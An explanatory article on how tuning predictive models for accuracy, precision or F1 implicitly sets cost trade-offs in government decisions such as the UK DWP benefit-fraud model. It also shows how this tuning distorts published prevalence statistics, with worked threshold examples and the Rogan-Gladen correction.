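# How tuning a model to accuracy or precision can lead to harmful policy decisions

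## How does a tuned model come to shape a policy?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses records of earlier cases to estimate something unknown about a person, place or document. Governments use such models to choose which benefit claims to check and which pupils to help, and to estimate how common something is in a population. Two of the most common measures developers use to judge a model are accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly, and precision, the share of the cases it picks out that have the property sought. Tuning a model means choosing its settings to make one of these measures as high as possible.

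A model can score well on the measure it was tuned for and still lead an agency to results the public would reject, such as many needless investigations or a badly wrong published statistic. This happens partly because of arithmetic and partly because of choices developers make before any official sees a result.

### From past records to a decision

Training a model starts with cases whose outcomes are already known. Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can request an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the general process as a loop. The department feeds data from past claims into a learning algorithm, which searches for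 patterns associated with fraud or error. The resulting model then scores new claims. The department pauses payment on high-scoring claims and sends them to a human reviewer, who either pays the claim or refers it for further investigation. The outcome goes back into the algorithm.

A developer first has to decide what the model should learn to predict, which is called the target. Databases seldom record fraud itself, but they do record decisions about suspected fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a target built from the outcomes of past requests. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, counts a referral as correct when staff then refuse the payment. A refusal may usually coincide with fraud, but it is not the same thing. A proxy target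 is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the policy is about.

The developer also chooses which years, claims and facts about each claimant go into the training data. Outsiders know little about this choice in the DWP's case. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields of the transparency record, many of them about data, from which the department had removed detail, saying that disclosure could help fraudsters. The developer then chooses the settings that control how complicated a pattern the algorithm may fit and how heavily each kind of mistake counts during training. Making missed frauds count for more will generally produce a model that gives doubtful cases higher scores.

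The model gives each new case a score, which developers usually intend as a probability. The agency flags or acts on a case only if its score reaches a threshold that someone has set. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the widely used free software library scikit-learn, distinguishes estimating the chance of rain tomorrow, which is a statistical question, from deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the software puts a case in the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5, a rule the manual describes as unsuitable for most uses. The library also offers a tool that tries different thresholds and keeps the one that performs best on the developer's chosen measure. In the manual's insurance example, the tool lowered the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the model flagged a very different set of cases even though their scores had not changed.

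The choice of measure therefore often determines the threshold, and with it whom the agency contacts. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes an earlier study of bail decisions, which describes a chain from data to prediction to decision and criticizes machine-learning work for typically stopping at the prediction. Medical researchers derived a formula for the best threshold in 1975, but the 2025 paper reviews the later literature and finds that practice has generally not followed it. The paper also discusses a medical tool that applies a threshold of 0.017 to every patient, regardless of age or other illnesses, and whose documentation gives no reason for the number.

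A model can flag people without any set procedure for acting on the flag. Wisconsin scores its school pupils with a Dropout Early Warning System, which developers refit each year on a past cohort. For each pupil, schools receive an estimated probability of graduating on time and a risk category of low, moderate or high. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how they responded.

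### Three routes into policy

Results from a model reach policy by three routes, and an error does different damage on each.

One way is for a score above the threshold to trigger action on a particular person. In the advances model, a high score sends the request to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score. Because the department mixes in requests from a control group, the employee also does not know that the model sent the request. Trendall reports that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's statement in October 2026 that it does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department apparently does not count a check by staff before payment as such a referral.

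The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that the department was using one machine-learning model and developing or testing four others. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that helps pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

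Other agencies have a fixed number of places on a programme and use a model to rank people. The threshold is then the score of the last person who gets a place. It moves with the budget, so someone may get help one year and miss it the next with the same score. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies programmes that look for the people in greatest need. It compares the gain from a better model with the gain from screening more people, and concludes that improving the model is not always the better choice.

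The remaining route involves no decision about an individual, so nobody is notified of one or appeals against it. An agency uses a model to classify many cases, then publishes the total or the share. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) warns that naive use of a model's labels biases estimates of hate crime drawn from texts. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a model to separate members of the public from officials among 29,238 speakers at city council meetings. The model correctly classified 87.7% of a hand-labelled set of 1,761. The study corrected for the model's mistakes because even a classifier with 90% accuracy can produce a share whose stated margin of error is far too narrow. The corrected estimate put the public's share of speakers between 31.3% and 35.5%.

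### An agency with 10,000 claims

In a hypothetical case, an agency has 10,000 benefit claims, 500 of which contain a serious error. A model scores every claim, and the agency is considering several thresholds for flagging claims. At the middle threshold, the model flags 400 claims, 220 of which do contain a serious error.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 220 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 400 |
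| Not flagged | 280 (false negatives) | 9,320 (true negatives) | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a claim without a serious error that the model flags. A false negative is a claim with a serious error that the model does not flag. The measures in the next table are all calculated from these four cells, using the standard formulas in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026).

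| Measure | Meaning | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that have a serious error | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that the model classifies correctly | (220 + 9,320) / 10,000 | 95.4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that have a serious error | 220 / 400 | 55% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of claims with a serious error that the model flags | 220 / 500 | 44% |
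| False positive rate | Share of claims without a serious error that the model flags | 180 / 9,500 | 1.9% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.55 × 0.44 / (0.55 + 0.44) | 0.49 |

The model is only slightly more accurate than a rule that flags no claims. That rule gets all 9,500 sound claims right and all 500 faulty ones wrong, for an accuracy of 95.0%. The model gets 40 more of the 10,000 claims right, because it finds 220 faulty claims but wrongly flags 180 sound ones. When errors are rarer, a model can be less accurate than the rule. Baygin and colleagues built a test of 10,000 cases with 100 positives, in which flagging nobody scored 99.0% and a screening model that found 80 of the positives scored 94.9%.

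The 180 false positives also produce two very different error rates in the table. They make up 45% of the claimants the agency flags, but less than 2% of all claimants without serious error. Both rates are correct, and an agency that publishes only one gives a very partial account of its errors.

Precision depends on the population as well as the model. Baygin and colleagues held a classifier's recall at 80% and its false positive rate at 10% and varied only the base rate. Precision fell from 88.9% when half the cases were positive to 0.8% when one in a thousand was, while accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. F1 leaves out true negatives, so in another of their tests it stayed at 0.900 while the number of true negatives rose from zero to 10,000.

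An agency therefore needs to measure its base rate independently of the model. Staff in the invented case have checked every claim, but a real agency can check a random sample. The DWP does this each year for five or six benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. For 2024-25, the department estimated that it had overpaid 3.3% of its benefit spending, and 9.7% for Universal Credit. These are shares of money, not claims, but they suggest that the invented 5% is plausible.

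Two further properties, AUC and calibration, concern the scores themselves and need no threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen claim with a serious error scores higher than a randomly chosen claim without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six tools that American courts use before trial, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives the example that about one in every hundred people with a predicted risk of 1% should experience the event. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one model with the same AUC (0.825) and the same accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 (76.9%), but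 the probabilities were about right in one, too extreme in another, and not extreme enough in the third.

Moving the threshold changes every figure in the second table except the base rate. Baygin and colleagues applied five common rules for picking a threshold to one set of scores with a 10% base rate. The rule that maximised F1 put the threshold at 0.568 and found 78% of the positive cases with 70% precision. A rule requiring at least 95% recall put it at 0.280, and precision dropped to 35%. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* explains to policymakers that whoever sets the threshold implicitly chooses which errors will be more common. The best threshold depends on the cost ratio, meaning how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive.

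### Unacceptable to whom?

None of these measures shows whether people would tolerate the result. From here on, a socially unacceptable outcome means one that the people it affects or the wider public would reject if they saw it, or one that is against the law. An outcome can be unacceptable by one of these three standards and acceptable by another. Examples of unacceptable outcomes would be many wrongful investigations, or errors that fall mostly on one group.

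When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, regulators in all four UK nations used statistical models to award exam grades. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the episode, found that the regulators had checked whether attainment gaps between groups would widen, and that they had not widened. The public still rejected the grades, largely because people perceived that poorer students had lost out, and the authorities reissued them based on what schools had originally submitted. The review advises anyone who commissions a model to ask whether its results are publicly acceptable even if they are "right".

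The public may misjudge what the people subject to a system will accept. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 987 people in the US and 1,462 in the UK to choose between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more benefit claims. Answers ran from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Benefit claimants were 5.9 points less willing to accept the program than non-claimants in the US, and 5.7 points less willing in the UK. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' answers overestimated them by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 points in the UK, even when UK participants were offered money for a good guess. These gaps are modest but run in the same direction in both samples. Claimants made up only a fifth of the representative US sample, so a public average mostly reflects the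 views of non-claimants.

Critics may still object to a system after a legal oversight body has closed its inquiry. The DWP's fairness assessment found that its advances model flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, although staff were no more likely to refuse a foreign national's request once the model had flagged it. The department promised to retrain the model and judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, then investigated possible discrimination by nationality. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the matter as closed in August 2026 with no further action, but this is not a court ruling that the system is lawful. Amnesty International had already told a parliamentary committee, in evidence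 that Trendall quotes, that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination, because it lacks the necessary data on race and gender.

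## What value judgement does an accuracy or precision target make?

Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, and an official can make that judgement openly. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest accuracy, precision or F1 also commits the agency to such a judgement, often without knowing what it is.

### Three thresholds for one model

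Suppose the agency with 10,000 claims is choosing between a strict threshold, the middle one from the earlier example, and a loose one. The model and its scores are the same for all three.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| True positives | 80 | 220 | 400 |
| False positives | 20 | 180 | 1,100 |
| False negatives | 420 | 280 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 95.4% | 88.0% |
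| Precision | 80% | 55% | 26.7% |
| Recall | 16% | 44% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

A developer who wanted the highest accuracy or precision would choose the strict threshold, and one who wanted the highest F1 would choose the middle one. The two thresholds differ by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, yet the middle one finds almost three times as many serious errors and wrongly flags nine times as many claimants. The agency can't choose sensibly between them without knowing how much harm each kind of mistake does.

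### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions have no cost. These costs can be money, but *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

If a claim has a calibrated score of p, it has a probability p of containing a serious error. Flagging it does harm only if the claim is sound, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone does harm only if the claim is faulty, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. The agency should flag the claim when the first cost is smaller than the second:

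(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is k times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k). It is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.2 when a false negative is four times as bad, and 0.8 when a false negative is only a quarter as bad.

Correct decisions often cost something too, so Elkan's general formula uses differences between costs. C_FP becomes the extra cost of flagging a sound claim compared with leaving it alone, and C_FN the extra cost of missing a faulty claim compared with flagging it. All the costs must then be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan found such a mistake in a cost table published with a German loan dataset. The table gave a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone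 who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two refusals should have had the same cost. A benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it counted the staff time spent checking sound claims but not faulty ones.

The formula also needs calibrated scores. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A developer with such a model should try several thresholds on real cases to find the best one.

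In the benefits example, the total cost is 20 + 420k at the strict threshold, 180 + 280k at the middle one, 1,100 + 100k at the loose one, and 500k if the model flags nobody.

| Cost ratio (k) | Flag nobody | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 62 | 208 | 1,110 |
| 1 | 500 | 440 | 460 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,280 | 1,020 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4,220 | 2,980 | 2,100 |

Flagging no claims is best when k is below 0.25. The strict threshold is best from 0.25 to about 1.14, the middle one from there to about 5.1, and the loose one from there to 84. Above 84, the agency would do better to flag every claim and ignore the model.

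These crossing points come from the extra claims that each step adds. Moving from strict to middle flags 300 more claims, of which 140 contain a serious error and 160 do not. The step is worthwhile if finding 140 errors outweighs 160 false positives, so k has to be above 160/140, or about 1.14. Moving from middle to loose adds 1,100 claims, and only 180 of them (16%) contain a serious error. The loose threshold's overall precision of 26.7% overstates how often these added claims contain a serious error, because it also counts the easier cases that the stricter thresholds flag.

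### Suspending payments or offering help

The best threshold depends heavily on what happens to people after their claims are flagged. Suppose first that the agency suspends payment on every flagged claim until someone checks it. Each false positive is then a household with a valid claim that temporarily loses its income. There are 20 such households at the strict threshold, 180 at the middle one and 1,100 at the loose one. Each false negative is an incorrect payment that continues.

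Someone who thinks a wrongful suspension is twice as bad as a missed error has a cost ratio of 0.5 and should prefer the strict threshold. Someone who thinks it is more than four times as bad should reject all three thresholds. Yet the strict threshold has a precision of 80%, and its accuracy of 95.6% is higher than the 95.0% the agency would get by flagging nobody. A model can therefore score well on both measures and still do more harm than good by the standards of the people judging it.

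Now suppose that the 500 serious errors are underpayments, and that a flag leads a caseworker to phone the household and offer help with the claim. A needless call wastes a few minutes, while a missed error may leave a family short of money for months. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless call, the total harm, measured in needless calls, is 8,420 at the strict threshold and 3,100 at the loose one. An agency that tuned for accuracy would still choose the strict threshold, which would leave 420 of the 500 underpaid households without help, compared with 100 at the loose threshold.

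In the extreme case, making an offer to someone who doesn't need it may be no worse than not making one. Elkan shows that the best policy is then to flag everyone, which an agency can do without a model. This usually doesn't apply to phone calls, because they take staff time, but it may apply to letters.

The harm from an error can also differ from one case to the next. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, it should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Suspending a benefit payment likewise does more harm to a household with no savings than to one with some. An agency that applies one threshold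 to everybody treats those harms as equal.

### Accuracy and the default of 0.5

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. Maximising it therefore minimises cost when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and for calibrated scores the threshold that does this is 0.5. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact relationship. It defines regret as the average cost of a model's mistakes, with weights for the two kinds that add up to 1. When both weights are one half, accuracy equals 1 minus twice the regret.

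In few public decisions are false positives and false negatives equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that a court that targeted accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. They also discuss screening for prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can lead to death. In their model, a man has the side effects of treatment whether or not he has cancer, so missing a cancer leads to death but spares him those side effects. Weighting the two mistakes equally therefore treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death for every patient, although patients disagree about this.

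Elkan notes that developers usually use learning algorithms designed to maximise accuracy, which implicitly apply a threshold of 0.5. An agency can therefore end up treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad because nobody changed the threshold.

Some developers prefer balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged. In scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, a worked example with 768 diabetes tests, tuning for balanced accuracy lowered the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.32. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 74.0% and balanced accuracy rose from 72.4% to 74.4%.

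Balanced accuracy also weights one kind of error against the other. It gives the same total weight to the positive cases and the negative cases, so each member of the smaller group counts for more. The benefits example has 19 sound claims for every faulty one, so missing one faulty claim counts as much as wrongly flagging 19 sound ones. The threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is therefore the base rate, 0.05. Balanced accuracy is 57.9% at the strict threshold, 71.1% at the middle one and 84.2% at the loose one. A developer could therefore justify any of the three thresholds by choosing a measure that favours it.

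Developers can also make this judgement when they rebalance the training data. When one class is rare, they often duplicate its cases or discard cases from the common class until the two are equal. Elkan proved that if the number of negative training cases is multiplied by t / (1 − t), the default threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a threshold of t with the original data. Cutting the 9,500 sound claims to 500 keeps one in 19, which has the same effect as a threshold of 0.05. Elkan recommends training on the original data and applying the chosen threshold to the model's probabilities. This also makes the judgement easier for other people to find.

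### F1 and the quality of the model

F1 has no fixed cost ratio. Its best threshold depends on how well the model performs. F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of cases with the property sought. Flagging one more case with a score of p adds an average of 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. A developer can keep raising F1 by lowering the threshold until the next case's score is half the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the highest F1 that the model can achieve.

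*Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues, 2013) gives the original proof. It starts from any set of flagged cases and shows that F1 never falls if one instead flags the cases whose probability is above half of that set's F1, so a single threshold is always among the best possible rules. It then proves that exactly one threshold equals half of its own F1, and that this threshold gives the maximum F1. Because F1 cannot be higher than 1, this threshold cannot be higher than 0.5. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives a shorter proof of a more general result that also covers scores that are not probabilities. It acknowledges the earlier work, though later writing such as *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) attributes the result to Lipton and colleagues.

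Setting 1 / (1 + k) equal to half of F1 gives a cost ratio, k, of 2 / F1 − 1. If 0.49 is the highest F1 the benefits model can reach, the threshold is about 0.24 and the cost ratio about 3.1. The cost ratio would be 1.5 for a better model with an F1 of 0.8, and 9 for a worse one with an F1 of 0.2. A wrongful suspension does a household the same harm in all three cases. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification*, accordingly treat maximising F1 as minimising costs that are unknown at the start.

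The threshold also depends on which other cases the model scores at the same time. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the model flags a case with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about two thirds, so the threshold is a third and the model does not flag the same case.

If a model has no useful information and gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximises F1. Lipton and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms and set the thresholds to maximise the average F1 across all the terms. The model had almost no useful information about some rare terms, and their thresholds fell nearly to zero. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002, and the model gave that term to more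 than a third of the test articles. A developer predicting only that term would have noticed the tiny F1 and rejected the model, but it was hard to see in an average over thousands of terms.

The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario has a programme that teaches families to manage a child's asthma, but it does not have room for every child. In *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)*, Ooi, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) built a model to choose which children to refer after a visit to the emergency department. They wanted high precision, so that most of the referred children would really be at high risk. But a model can get perfect precision by flagging one child correctly and no others, so they chose F1, which also includes recall.

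The test set had 1,237 children. Within a year, 352 of them had another emergency visit for asthma, an asthma education session or a visit to a lung specialist, which was the outcome the model was built to predict. The final threshold was 0.25, almost exactly half of the model's F1 of 0.51. The model found 81.5% of the 352 children with a precision of 37.1%, so it flagged about 770 children, or 62% of the test set, even though places in the programme are limited.

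The hospital's existing referral rule had a lower F1, 0.334, but a higher precision, 52.8%. The comparison is inexact because Ooi and colleagues used a narrower definition of the outcome when they scored the rule. Still, they wanted precision, chose F1 as a compromise, and ended up with less precision than the existing rule. Flagging every child would have given an F1 of 0.442, also well above the existing rule's.

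A threshold of 0.25 implies that missing a child at risk is three times as bad as referring a child needlessly. Doctors might agree, or think the ratio should be higher, but Ooi and colleagues chose the threshold using the model's F1 score. They also built a second model to predict hospital admission, which they describe as the more important outcome and one they would not want to miss. They chose its threshold using F1 too, and the model found only 45.9% of the cases. Neither model is in clinical use yet. Instead of using a threshold, the hospital could rank the children by score and refer as many as it has places for.

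### Fixed budgets and AUC

Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on whether the agency can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of places, and whether it knows the right threshold when it chooses the model. The table shows their recommendations, where K is the number of places.

| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit, or accuracy if costs are equal | Brier score, log loss |
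| Fixed number of places | Precision or recall among the top K | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

Net benefit weights false positives according to the chosen threshold. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's scores and the actual outcomes, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss is similar but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The value judgement in a precision target depends heavily on whether the number of flags is fixed. If it isn't, a developer can maximise precision by raising the threshold until only the surest cases are flagged, because precision gives no weight to missed cases (false negatives).

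When models must flag exactly K cases, the relative weight of false positives and false negatives doesn't affect which model is best. If P cases have the property sought and a model finds TP of them, it produces K − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives. If each false negative counts as much as k false positives, the weighted total of errors is (K − TP) + k(P − TP), or K + kP − (1 + k)TP. Only TP differs between models, so the model with the most true positives has the lowest total whatever the value of k. An agency with 400 places can therefore compare models by their precision among the top 400 without having to agree on k.

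An agency cannot avoid the argument when it decides how many places to fund. In the benefits example, going from 400 places to 1,500 is worthwhile only if k is above 5.1. Flores and colleagues also warn that measures of this kind make sense only if more than K people would benefit from a flag. An agency that suspends and checks 1,500 claims because it has the staff to do so will suspend 1,100 sound ones.

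AUC involves a judgement about costs even though it needs no threshold. Flores and colleagues build on a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that the AUC of a calibrated model is a weighted average of its performance at many cost ratios, with weights that come from the model's own scores. In the benefits example, the average score equals the base rate of 5%, and a threshold of 5% corresponds to a cost ratio of 19. Nobody at the agency chose that ratio, which reflects how rare serious errors are rather than how much harm they do. Two models with differently distributed scores will also have different weights, so comparing their AUCs may mean judging each by a different standard.

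### Is a standard measure a neutral default?

Developers have a reasonable defence for using standard measures. They often do not know how much weight to give false positives relative to false negatives, ministers have not told them, and the public disagrees about it. A developer who made up a number would be putting their own values into public policy. A standard measure at least lets outsiders compare models.

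Researchers commonly evaluate models by accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among the papers that sorted cases into two classes, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference (55.8% of papers), and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability (61.3%). At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% of papers used AUC and 33.6% used accuracy. The team checked a handful of papers by hand and found the results for accuracy and AUC reliable. The survey does not cover government systems, so it gives no direct evidence of what agencies do.

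The problem with the defence is that the standard measures imply different cost ratios. In the benefits example, the ratio is 1 for accuracy, about 3 for F1 and 19 for balanced accuracy, and each leads to a different threshold. A developer who picks a measure therefore also picks a cost ratio. Nor is a ratio of 1 a natural midpoint. If everyone involved agrees that a missed case is 5 to 50 times as bad as a needless phone call, tuning for accuracy applies a ratio that none of them would accept.

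Standard measures can also give a model with incorrect probabilities a better score than one with correct probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, describes accuracy, F1 and all other measures of classification as "improper" in this sense at medically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the base rate.

People who cannot agree on an exact cost ratio can often agree on a range, and Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's performance over only that range. They tested this on decisions about tamoxifen, a drug doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Experts recommend prescribing it at risk thresholds that vary from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59 and 32. One of the four models tested had been adjusted to work well near a threshold of 2%. Its Brier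 score, which covers all possible thresholds, was the worst, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, so a developer relying on that score would have rejected it. Over the range doctors use, however, it performed best, with an average cost of 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

A range for the cost ratio may also be enough to choose a threshold. In the benefits example, two people who put the ratio at 2 and 5 should both choose the middle threshold. If they put it at 3 and 10, they need different thresholds, and they can't resolve that disagreement by measuring the model's performance.

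The defence is stronger when developers are only comparing models and someone else will set the threshold later. If one model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than another at every threshold, it is better regardless of how harmful each kind is. If a model's scores are calibrated, an agency can also replace a threshold chosen for accuracy with one based on those harms, without retraining the model.

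## How does tuning distort the statistics and maps that governments read?

When an agency estimates how common something is by counting the cases a model flags, the count includes false positives and leaves out false negatives, so it is right only if the two errors are equal in number. Tuning for accuracy, precision or F1 does not aim for that balance.

The share of cases that the agency reports is

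reported share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

In the benefits example, 5% of claims contain a serious error. At the middle threshold, the model flags 44% of these, or 2.2% of all claims. It also flags 1.9% of the sound claims, another 1.8% of all claims, so the agency reports an error rate of 4%. It would report 1% at the strict threshold and 15% at the loose one.

An agency would therefore publish a fifth of the true rate if its developer tuned the model for accuracy, and three times the true rate if the developer tuned it for balanced accuracy. If the developer retuned the model from the middle threshold to the loose one between two annual reports, the published rate would jump from 4% to 15% with no change in the claims.

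### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An agency that knows its model's recall and false positive rate can solve the equation for the base rate. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

base rate = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

At the middle threshold this gives (0.04 − 0.0189) / (0.44 − 0.0189) = 0.0211 / 0.4211, or 5%. The strict and loose thresholds also give 5%.

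The answer is exact here because both error rates come from the same 10,000 claims. A real agency would estimate them from a sample, and a small mistake would change the answer. If it put the false positive rate at 2.5% instead of 1.9%, the corrected figure would be 3.6%. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) separates the uncertainty in the corrected figure into three sources: the recall estimate, the false positive rate estimate and the main survey. Enlarging the samples used to estimate the two error rates sometimes reduces this uncertainty more than enlarging the survey does. The formula is useless if recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, because it then divides by almost zero.

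The correction can also give an impossible negative estimate, which happens whenever the reported share is below the false positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). If the benefits model flagged only 1.5% of next year's claims at the middle threshold, the corrected error rate would be about −0.9%. Researchers usually replace such a figure with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did when it used a language model to sort pairs of items from scientific reviews into similar and not similar.

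That study measured the language model's error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704, and it lists as a limitation its assumption that the rates were the same throughout. This assumption is the hardest for an agency to check. Suppose claimants start making a new kind of error that the benefits model finds harder to detect, and recall falls from 44% to 30% while the true error rate stays at 5%. The model would flag 3.3% of claims. An agency that corrected this figure using the old recall would also estimate the true error rate at 3.3%, and would report an improvement that had not happened.

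### Counting human values in text

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests how tuning affects counts on real data. Researchers use text classifiers to measure which values political parties and news media appeal to, such as security or achievement. Yeste and Rosso's classifier gives each sentence a probability for each of 19 values. They compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences not used in training, taken from news articles and party manifestos.

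They chose thresholds on a separate set of labelled documents. With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer mentions of values than the experts did. With a threshold tuned for macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values, it found 28% more than the experts. They also set each value's threshold so that the classifier would flag that value as often as the experts had in the separate set. This brought the total within 1% of the experts', with a macro-F1 of 0.336, compared with 0.335 for the tuned threshold. A developer who looked only at macro-F1 would have had no reason to prefer either method.

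The overcount happens because the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. These values are rare and hard to detect, so F1 was low and the tuned threshold was between 0.23 and 0.29. The classifier therefore marked the value as present in many sentences where it was probably absent. Tuning for F1 can also produce an undercount, as in the benefits example, where it gives 4% instead of 5%.

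Matching the prevalence works only if the new texts resemble the labelled ones. Yeste and Rosso's documents came from nine languages, and with the matched thresholds, the total for a single language was off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

### Comparisons between groups

Governments often want to know whether something is more common in one region or group than in another. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, a difference of 8 percentage points. A classifier with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences, so the measured difference is only 3.6 points. The average of the two measured shares is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%.

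When a model has the same recall and false positive rate in two groups, the measured difference between the groups equals the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). If 4% of benefit claims in one region and 8% in another contained errors, the regions would appear 0.6 percentage points apart at the strict threshold, 1.7 at the middle one and 2.7 at the loose one. An official might reasonably conclude from the smaller figures that the regions need no separate treatment.

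The table shows how the size of differences changed in Yeste and Rosso's data. On average, a slope of 1 means that differences kept their true size, and a slope of 0.5 means that they halved.

| Method | Total compared with experts | Slope, manifestos and news | Slope, pairs of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 39% too low | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 28% too high | 1.17 | 0.69 |
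| Thresholds matched to prevalence | 1% too high | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | Correct | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Matched thresholds with Rogan-Gladen correction | 4% too high | 2.56 | 1.60 |

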